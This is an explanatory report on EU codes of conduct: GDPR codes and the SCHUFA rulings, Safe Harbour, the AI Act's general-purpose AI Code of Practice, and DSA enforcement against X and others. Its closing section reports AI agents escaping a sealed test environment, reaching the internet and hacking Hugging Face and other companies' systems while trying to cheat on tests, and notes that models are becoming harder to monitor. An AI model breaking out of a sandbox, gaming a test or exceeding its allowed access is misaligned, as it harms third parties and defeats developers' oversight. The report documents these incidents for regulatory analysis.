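The judgment left open how much a code counts when the law gives no answer as clear as the six-month register period. German courts soon faced that question over ordinary unpaid bills, which creditors report directly to SCHUFA. In one case, reported in heise online's *Credit data storage*, a person had paid three debts up to 21 months late, and SCHUFA kept the records and rated the person's risk of default "very critical". The appeal court in Cologne read the SCHUFA judgment as requiring immediate deletion after payment and awarded the plaintiff €500.

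On 18 December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision and sent the case back. The data had not come from a public register, so storing it for longer did not undermine a deletion period set by legislators. The credit agencies' revised code, which the Hessian commissioner had approved with effect from January 2025, lets them keep records of settled debts for three years, or 18 months if the person paid within 100 days of the report and has no other negative entries. The court considered this a generally appropriate balance of interests, but said people must be able to show special circumstances that justify a shorter period.

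Lower courts adopted the formula within days. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 23.12.2025* (2025), the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg) said it intended to dismiss a debtor's appeal. The debtor wanted to buy a home and argued that the debts came from rash decisions made when young and on a low income. The court replied that only quite exceptional circumstances could justify departing from the code's periods, and that these interests were not unusual enough because nearly everyone in this position wants credit and wants to avoid the stigma. A Munich appeal court read the Federal Court's ruling the same way in a January 2026 decision published on Gesetze Bayern (2026).

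In practice, this comes close to a presumption, because SCHUFA points to the code and the debtor has to explain why the case is exceptional. It is not a presumption in law, since the code's periods carry weight only as long as judges agree that they strike a fair balance. A court that concluded three years was too long would not have to defer to the commissioner's approval.

Lawyers for business have read the ruling more generously. Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026) calls it "a clear safe harbour" for a three-year period. That is an overstatement, because the Federal Court required room for individual exceptions. The firm also points to a passage, not necessary to the decision, which indicates that following an approved code can carry considerable weight when a court assesses compliance and liability for damages. If other courts follow this,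 codes may be more useful against private claims than the text of the GDPR suggests, since Article 82, on damages, does not mention them.

### How many codes exist, and why so few

After eight years there are a few dozen codes at most. *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority, CNIL, showed 21 across Europe in April 2026, but it omits some codes in the EDPB's register, such as one for Austrian internet providers. The register has 39 entries, but at least seven are national rules on accrediting monitoring bodies, and the German credit agencies' code appears twice. *Echoes of Synergy*, by EU Cloud CoC, the organisation behind the EU Cloud Code, put the total in 2024 at two transnational codes and six national ones. The number has probably not tripled since then, because the register includes older codes that this count must have missed or excluded.

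Most codes are narrow, such as Luxembourg's for temporary employment agencies and Denmark's for parish councils that handle personal data in pastoral care. The two codes for cloud services probably matter most commercially. The Belgian authority approved the EU Cloud Code in May 2021, and CISPE's code, which the French authority supervises, covers companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Both concern processors. A hospital that hires a cloud company must satisfy itself that the company offers sufficient guarantees, and the company's adherence to a code with outside monitoring can save the hospital part of that work. Winning such customers may be worth more to a cloud company than any credit it receives from a regulator.

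Bureaucracy partly explains the slow start. GDPR.pl, a Polish data protection site, noted that the EDPB adopted its guidelines on codes only in June 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect, and that each national authority then had to write accreditation rules for monitoring bodies. Scope Europe and the Commission have both called for clearer procedures and more active encouragement from authorities, though Scope Europe earns its income from codes and so has a financial interest in blaming the procedure.

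Incentives are probably at least as important. An association has to pay for years of drafting and negotiation, and its members then submit to an additional supervisor. In return, they get evidence that an authority may find unconvincing and possibly a lower fine if they are penalised. Harmonised standards offer manufacturers a much better trade-off, which may be one reason they are much more common.

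### The Safe Harbour: strong legal weight on a company's own word

The EU once gave a voluntary privacy text much greater legal weight, with much weaker checks. Under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, companies could freely send personal data only to countries that protected it adequately. The United States had no general privacy law, so in July 2000 the Commission decided that US companies following seven "Safe Harbour" principles, on matters such as notice, security and access, would count as providing adequate protection.

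A company joined by declaring to the US Department of Commerce each year that it followed the principles. It had to publish a privacy policy and name a body to resolve complaints, but it could verify its own compliance internally. The Department put the company on a public list, and European firms could then send it data without a special contract. If the declaration was false, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue the company for deceiving consumers. European data protection authorities could suspend transfers only under narrow conditions. The declaration was therefore close to conclusive in law, although no official had examined how the company handled data.

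The Australian consultancy Galexia checked the Safe Harbour membership list in 2008. It found 1,109 current members, of which only 348 passed a basic check on the principle that requires an enforceable and affordable way to resolve complaints. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed to be members. By September 2013 membership had grown to 3,246, and Galexia counted 427 false claims. The European Commission cited these figures that November when it called for reforms. European customers could not trust a Safe Harbour statement on a website, although many false claims came from companies that had let their certification lapse, so the figures do not measure how many companies misused data.

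The FTC did not bring a Safe Harbour case until 2009. By the end of the programme in 2015 it had acted against 39 companies, less than a tenth of the number of false claims that Galexia found in 2013 alone. Almost all these cases were against companies that wrongly claimed to be certified. The exceptions were Google, Facebook and Myspace, members that the FTC accused of breaking the programme's principles. The FTC acted more often after Europeans complained, announcing 12 settlements in January 2014 and 13 more in August 2015.

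### Schrems I and the successors

The Safe Harbour ended because of a legal challenge over US surveillance, not because of false claims. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed that US agencies had wide access to data held by American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending user data to the United States. The authority refused because the Commission had already found that Safe Harbour companies protected data adequately. Schrems challenged the refusal in court, and the case reached the Court of Justice.

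In October 2015 the Court declared the Commission's decision invalid. It held that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to protection in the EU. The Safe Harbour principles bound only the companies that had joined, not US public authorities, and a company had to disregard them wherever they conflicted with US national security requirements. The Commission had made no finding that US law limited public authorities' access to the transferred data or gave Europeans an effective remedy. The Court also held that the Commission could not take away national data protection authorities' power to examine complaints such as Schrems's.

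The Court accepted that a country may rely on self-certification, but the system's reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. The Court saw no need to examine the content of the Safe Harbour principles because it had already found the decision invalid on other grounds. Perfect compliance by every member would therefore not have saved the Safe Harbour, since a company's promises cannot limit its own government's powers.

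The Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, adding an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance and more checks by the Department of Commerce. Companies still certified themselves, and false claims continued. In 2019, for example, the FTC alleged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had kept claiming membership after its certification lapsed. The Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems, again because of US surveillance law and the lack of an effective remedy.

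A third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has been in place since July 2023. According to the European Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR, it rests on a presidential order that limits intelligence agencies to necessary and proportionate access and gives Europeans a means of redress. US companies still join by self-certification, but the order's safeguards apply to all data sent to US companies, including data sent under ordinary contracts.

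In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed the first court challenge to the Framework, brought by the French member of parliament Philippe Latombe, who appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court assessed US law as it stood in July 2023, before the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The removals left the board, a US watchdog with a role in reviewing the new safeguards, without a quorum. A presidential order is also easier to withdraw than a statute, and thousands of companies could lose their basis for receiving European data even if they had kept all their commitments.

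## What does a company gain by signing the EU's code for general-purpose AI?

A company that signs the GPAI Code gains a ready-made way to show the European Commission that it meets its duties under the AI Act, although the Commission can still find that it falls short. The Code has about as much legal weight as a GDPR code and much less than a harmonised standard. Most of the practical benefit comes from the Commission's promise to supervise signatories differently, a policy it could change without amending the Act.

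### The duties behind the Code

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU is its provider. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
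- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models whose parameters are public, unless the models pose systemic risk.

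Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must test the model, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model against theft and attack.

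These duties bind every provider, whether or not it has signed the code. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not demand information, seek access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026.

Article 55 covers the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk in a single sentence. It does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much, and the Code is meant to provide those details.

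### How the Code was drafted

Neither the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act nor the first positions of the Council and Parliament included codes of practice for general-purpose AI models. Negotiators added them in the final closed-door talks, apparently after France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 that developers of large models regulate themselves through compulsory codes.

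The AI Office started the drafting in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. According to a European Commission Q&A, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and national governments sent in over 1,600 written submissions. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They finished the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

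Unlike the technical committees that write harmonised standards, the experts did not need consensus and could adopt a measure that most participants opposed. Industry still had better access than other groups, because model providers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large plenary meetings. The Act partly supports this arrangement, since it allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academics "may support the process".

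The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all providers, and the third applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. The AI Office wrote the template for the training-content summary separately from the Code, so providers must use it even if they don't sign.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divided the safety and security chapter into ten commitments. The first is the most important. Each signatory must write its own Safety and Security Framework, follow it and keep it up to date. Several developers already had frontier safety policies of this kind, but the chapter specifies what the document must contain:

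- the points in a model's development at which the company will run quick extra tests;
- the tiers of risk it uses to decide whether a model is acceptable, with its reasons for choosing them;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to go ahead;
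- who in the company is responsible for managing the risk.

For example, a developer might set a lower tier for models that save a trained biologist some time, and a higher one for models that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If its best model has reached only the lower tier, its framework must still describe the safeguards the higher tier would require. The developer must also estimate when its models will reach the higher tier and explain the assumptions behind the estimate, which can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

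Before releasing a model, the signatory carries out a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering outside evidence such as records of past incidents, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
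3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Each company chooses its own tiers and criteria. The chapter doesn't specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so two signatories could test similar models, reach different decisions and both comply with the Code.

That freedom has limits, since the framework must be at least "state-of-the-art" and the company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. A signatory can loosen a threshold, but it must record the change and the reason in a changelog. It must also review the framework within 12 months of releasing a model, or sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. The review must list and explain every instance in which the company did not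 follow its own framework, and an investigator could later request that record.

Other commitments concern how the company is organised. Under Commitment 8, a signatory assigns four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. It must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, includes a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities because this part of the commitment most needed clarification.

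### Legal effect, provision by provision

The main limit is that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", as Samwald and colleagues wrote at the start of the chapter. Four provisions of the Act give the Code its legal effect. The wording below is the version in force since 27 July 2026.

| Provision | Legal effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(4) | Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate that they meet the documentation and copyright duties | No presumption of conformity; applies only until a harmonised standard is published |
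| Article 55(2) | Providers may do the same for the systemic-risk duties | Same limits |
| Article 56(6) | The Commission assesses whether a code adequately covers the duties and publishes the result | The assessment is of the code, not of any company |
| Article 101(1) | The Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine | No amount or percentage |

Suppose a signatory follows its framework and releases a model, which criminals then use for a cyberattack that the company's tests did not anticipate. The company can submit its framework, test results and risk estimates as evidence that it met Article 55. The Commission must consider them, but it may still conclude that the testing was inadequate, without first having to prove that the Code was deficient.

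A provider that does not adhere to the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Like a signatory, it has to produce evidence, but it also has to persuade the Commission that its method is good enough. A signatory can skip most of that argument because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate in August 2025. That finding would make it awkward for the Commission to argue that a company breached the Act by following the Code in full. A court would have more freedom to find a breach, as the SCHUFA case showed for a code that a data protection authority had approved.

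The benefit depends on following the Code, so a company that signs and then ignores it has no better evidence of compliance than one that never signed. It is less clear what happens to a company that follows every measure without signing. It could presumably submit the same documents and point out that they match the Code, but the Commission reserves its lighter supervision for signatories.

### "Approved" codes and "general validity"

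Much of the commentary on the Code is out of date because the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 rewrote Article 56(6). Under the original text, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code was adequate. Separately, the Commission could "approve" a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a formal measure that a committee of member states votes on.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. Read literally, "approved" meant approved through an implementing act, so signatories could not have relied on a code that had only an adequacy assessment. A Commission Q&A seemed for a time to support this reading.

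The alternative reading in academic commentary was that a code was "approved" once it had been assessed as adequate, and that general validity was a second, optional step. This reading matched the procedure for GDPR codes and meant that signatories would not be relying on a code with no legal effect. The European Commission (2025) adopted it in its July 2025 guidelines, which describe the effects of adhering to a code "assessed as adequate".

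The Act did not explain what general validity would change. According to the same academic analysis, general validity would have made the Code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, for signatories and non-signatories alike. That would have made the Code close to compulsory. But this interpretation is hard to reconcile with Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which let providers that do not follow an approved code demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and make no exception for codes with general validity.

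The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its assessment. The Board, which represents the member states, used to make that assessment jointly with the AI Office, so the member states now have less formal influence over it.

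According to Recital 41 of the Omnibus, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, legislators did not consider a formal act strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. Articles 53 and 55 still contain the word "approved", but after the change it can hardly mean anything except "assessed as adequate".

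PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (July 2025) stated that the Commission could give codes general validity through implementing acts. That was correct at the time, and many law firm briefings from then probably contain the same statement.

The Commission can no longer extend a code to companies that refuse to sign it. But if it finds a code inadequate, Article 56(9) still lets it replace that code with common rules for implementing Articles 53 and 55. This gives the industry a reason to keep the Code credible.

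### How the Commission says it will supervise providers

In its guidance on signing, the European Commission says it will supervise signatories differently from other companies, by focusing on whether they adhere to the Code. It says signatories will also benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take.

Providers that do not sign the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. These providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission's formal guidelines set out the same policy.

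Requests for access could be a significant burden. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' demands can include source code, model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. It can use these powers against signatories too, so signing may reduce how often a company receives such requests but does not rule them out.

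Signing early had another advantage, which has now expired. The AI Office promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. It recognised that some measures, such as better cybersecurity, take time.

Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Since terms such as "state-of-the-art" and "appropriate" are open to interpretation, taking part in those discussions could be worth more than the saving in paperwork.

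A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. It then loses the benefits of signing, but its duties under the Act stay the same. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. When the text changes, the Office will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a company does not commit itself in advance to stricter measures.

All of this is a statement of policy. EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its published guidelines or explain why it has not, which gives signatories some protection. But the promises of "focus" and "trust" are vague, so signatories would find it difficult to prove in court that the Commission had broken them.

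### OpenAI, xAI and Meta

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. About 26 companies accepted the original invitation in 2025. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
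|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and security | None |
| Documentation and copyright duties | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means | Must show other adequate means |
| Systemic-risk duties, where they apply | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means |
| Training-content summary | Must use the template | Must use the template | Must use the template |
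| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Same | Same |

Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Such explanations give the AI Office a company's own account of its practices to start from, but also specific statements to check.

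xAI said when it signed that it supported the safety chapter but considered the Code's copyright provisions an overreach. The Act expressly allows a partial signature only in the opposite case, where a provider whose models pose no systemic risk limits itself to the Article 53 duties. The Commission accepted xAI's choice anyway, and noted that the company would have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Companies can therefore treat the Code as three separate codes and sign the parts they like.

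Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

The Commission rejects the claim about scope, maintaining in its Q&A that the Code "does not impose obligations" and does not extend those in the Act. That is formally correct, since nobody has to sign. But Meta has a point, because the Code requires a "healthy risk culture" and forecasts of when a model will reach the next risk tier, and Article 55 mentions neither. The Commission can reply that these are ways of carrying out the general duty to assess and mitigate risk, and that a company with a better method may use it. How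 much the dispute matters depends on how the AI Office uses a gap analysis. If it treats every gap as a failure that the company must justify, Meta will have to explain why it hasn't taken measures it never agreed to.

Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is weaker. A company that signs can face arguments about whether its framework is state-of-the-art, but refusing to sign exposes it to a wider argument about what would count as adequate at all.

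### How large could a fine be?

*Article 101* in the European Commission's consolidated text caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. Above that level the percentage sets the limit:

- With a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover.
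- With a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling is €1.2 billion.

The rule is harsh on small developers. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of its two figures, but Article 101 has no such exception. The Commission must still keep fines proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to face the maximum.

The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, such as breaching the Act, giving misleading answers to a request for information or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing.

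When the Commission sets a fine, it looks at the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and must also consider commitments made in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify that these commitments lower the fine. According to Orrick, adherence "may be a mitigating factor", so the Commission could still give no reduction. It might also count a broken commitment against a company, as EU data protection authorities can do with a breached GDPR code.

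There is no published formula for how much adherence to the Code reduces a fine. In competition cases, the Commission follows guidelines under which it calculates a basic amount from the company's sales and then adjusts it. The July 2026 implementing regulation for AI models covers procedure, such as deadlines and access to documents, but contains no method for calculating fines and no discount for signatories. A company facing a maximum fine of €1.2 billion cannot tell whether following the Code would save it €1 million or €300 million. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase any fine, so judges may end up deciding how much adherence counts.

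The Code could matter more at an earlier stage, when the Commission has to show intent or negligence. A signatory that followed the Code carefully would have a good argument that it was not negligent. If a signatory had broken its own framework, the Commission could use that document to show that it knew what it should have done.

### Is the Code still voluntary?

Signing is voluntary. The Act contains no penalty for declining, signatories can leave at any time, and large companies have refused all or part of the Code. The Omnibus also removed general validity, the only mechanism that might have extended the Code to companies that had not signed it.

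Companies that don't sign the Code may still not be free to ignore its content. A non-signatory that submits a gap analysis has to study the Code and account for each difference. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, when the AI Office sent those requests in August 2026, it expected that providers had signed the Code or were "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the AI Office, so this is an informed outsider's description, not official policy. The wording is still notable because the Act requires non-signatories to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the Code's chapters. If the AI Office does not keep the two separate in practice, the Code will become the standard for non-signatories too.

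The Commission's October report on Commitment 8 also shows how easily a voluntary text starts to be treated as law. It interprets the Code with the methods that lawyers use for EU legislation, including the principle that a rule should be read in a way that makes it effective. Its summary describes providers as "required" to take the measures, though that wording is natural for a company that has signed.

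The pressure to adopt the Code is still weaker than the pressure in the German market for pipe fittings, where manufacturers had no practical alternative to one private body's certificate. A large AI developer can afford the lawyers and engineers needed to defend its own approach, and the Commission has to consider that approach on its merits. A small developer may adopt the Code because writing and defending an alternative could take more work. Signing is therefore voluntary, but the Code's content is better described as a benchmark.

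## Do EU regulators treat signatories differently in practice?

There is little sign so far that EU regulators treat signatories differently. They have investigated both companies that signed codes and companies that refused, and a company's cooperation once a problem appears seems to matter more than its signature. Most of the evidence comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and has produced several years of cases. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and regulators have so far only asked questions.

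### How codes count under the Digital Services Act

The DSA imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the systemic risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The Commission supervises them and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

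Under Article 45, the Commission and a board of national regulators encourage companies to draw up voluntary codes of conduct, and they also check whether the codes achieve their aims. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the board may "invite" them to take action. The article contains no penalty for breaking a code.

Most of a code's legal effect comes from recital 104, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties. Following a code may count as an appropriate way to reduce a risk, although taking part "should not in itself presume compliance". The recital adds that if the Commission invites a company to join a code and the company refuses without a proper explanation, the Commission may consider the refusal when deciding whether the company broke the law. The AI Act has no equivalent passage. Meta lost the benefits of the GPAI Code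 by refusing to sign it, but its refusal is not evidence of a breach.

Signing a DSA code also makes a large platform's audit longer. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditors must check any commitments the company made under a recognised code as well as its legal duties. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to respond to the recommendations and must justify any that it rejects.

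### The disinformation code, from self-regulation to the DSA

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were the first technology companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, in October 2018. The code had no basis in statute. Signatories promised, among other things, to label political advertising, close fake accounts and help researchers, and they reported on their own progress.

The code was poorly monitored and produced weak results. In 2020 the Commission found that companies applied it inconsistently across platforms and countries, and that it lacked common indicators of progress. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the code had fallen short of its goal of holding platforms accountable. Both criticisms were mainly about evidence. The companies chose what to report, so outsiders could not tell how far they had kept their promises.

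A much longer version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months and provide figures for individual countries. Signatories could still choose which commitments to accept. When the first reports appeared in early 2023, the Commission singled out Twitter's for lacking data and information about work with fact-checkers.

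More detailed reporting did not ensure better compliance. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, assessed what Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had reported for the first half of 2024. It judged their efforts limited and inconsistent, and said the reports often contained too little data to verify a claim. Some of the observatory's members would benefit if platforms spent more on fact-checking, but the Commission had found the same lack of data in 2020.

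In February 2025 the Commission and the board recognised the text as a DSA code of conduct with effect from 1 July 2025, when its commitments became subject to the annual audit. Before then, several signatories cut back their commitments. Google told the Commission that it would leave the fact-checking commitments, according to a letter Axios obtained. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, found that the large platforms had committed to nearly a third fewer measures than in 2022, and nearly two thirds fewer on support for fact-checking.

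The timing suggests that companies promised less because an auditor would now check their promises. Part of the fall has other explanations. A new EU law on political advertising made some commitments redundant, and Meta had already announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme, for reasons that had little to do with European audits. Still, a regulator that gives a voluntary code more legal weight should expect some companies to sign up to less of it.

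### Did leaving the code count against X?

Twitter (now X) left the disinformation code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, said the company could run but not hide, because fighting disinformation would soon be a legal duty. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, acknowledged that the code was voluntary but warned that by leaving it Twitter had "attracted a lot of attention" and that officials would scrutinise its compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently".

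The Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December, its first under the DSA. It based them on X's risk assessment, transparency report and answers to questions, some of which concerned illegal content after the Hamas attacks on Israel. The investigation covered illegal content and information manipulation, including whether Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, worked well enough. It also covered three more technical matters.

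Those three matters were the grounds of the Commission's decision in December 2025, which fined X €120 million. The Commission found that:

- X sold blue checkmarks, which users had known as a sign of a verified identity, without properly checking who was behind an account;
- its public database of advertisements lacked important information and was hard to search;
- it obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data.

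The DSA imposes all three duties on X whether or not it belongs to a code, so the fine was not a penalty for leaving the code. It was also not a ruling on what users may post, although US Vice President JD Vance had described the expected fine as punishment for "not engaging in censorship". The code might matter in the part of the case on information manipulation, which was still open when the Commission imposed the fine. In that part, recital 104 could allow the Commission to ask why X had given up the code's measures and whether it had adequately replaced them.

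Jourová's remarks do support a narrower claim, that leaving made officials more interested in X. That is hard to separate from everything else happening at the company, which had dismissed much of its trust and safety staff and restored many suspended accounts. A comparison with other companies helps more:

| Company | Disinformation code | Commission action under the DSA by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
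| X | Left in May 2023 | Proceedings from December 2023; €120 million fine |
| TikTok | Signatory | Proceedings from February 2024, and again over election risks in December 2024; binding commitments on its advertising database, without a fine |
| Meta | Signatory | Proceedings from April 2024, partly on disinformation; preliminary finding that it obstructed researchers |
| AliExpress | Never signed | Proceedings from March 2024; binding commitments on several issues, without a fine |

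Meta and TikTok, both signatories, faced proceedings over the kind of risk the code addresses. In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that both companies made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data, one of the failings it fined X for.

On the day the Commission fined X, partly over its advertising database, it closed a similar case against TikTok without a fine, after TikTok offered improvements that the Commission made binding. AliExpress, an online marketplace that is not part of the disinformation code, also avoided a fine on several points by offering commitments. Willingness to settle explains both results better than membership of the code does.

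X also joined the DSA's code on illegal hate speech in January 2025, while the Commission was already investigating how it handled illegal content. Joining did not end that investigation.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission says it will focus its supervision of GPAI Code signatories on whether they follow the Code, and will ask other providers for more explanation. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as officials' first choice and formal powers as an option if dialogue is not enough. Officials had held such dialogues since 2025, and they describe the same approach for providers generally, with no separate track for signatories.

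The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Only about two dozen companies have signed the Code, so some recipients must have been non-signatories. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, a distinction based on the kind of model rather than on whether the company had signed. Nobody has published the questionnaires, so non-signatories may also have had to answer more questions, but no public account describes such a difference.

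Signatories' relations with the AI Office varied even before August. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic came under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as promising that the AI Office would get access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Both companies had signed the whole Code, but the regulator's tone depended on each company's conduct, as it had with TikTok and X.

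### The agents that broke out of their tests

The incidents that now dominate enforcement happened shortly before the powers took effect. According to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

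Nine days later Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Officials confirmed to Reuters that both developers had told the Commission before going public (Foo, 2026). The officials were still in contact with both developers and had not decided whether to follow up.

Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, that the AI Office judged these insufficient, and that by mid-October it had sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked whether models run in environments that they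 cannot break out of.

The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from reporting by the news site Rapporteur.

The incidents bear on the Article 55 duties to mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models. The Code is more specific:

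- Loss of control and cyberattacks are both on its list of risks that every signatory must assess.
- Its security commitment includes isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out of the company's systems.
- A signatory has five days to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

Telling the Commission before the public is consistent with the last of these, but it does not show that either company met the deadline, which runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

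In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face breach was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel's statement is not a legal finding, but an investigator could use the same facts to argue that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate under Article 55, or that they were not "state-of-the-art" as the Code demands.

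### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

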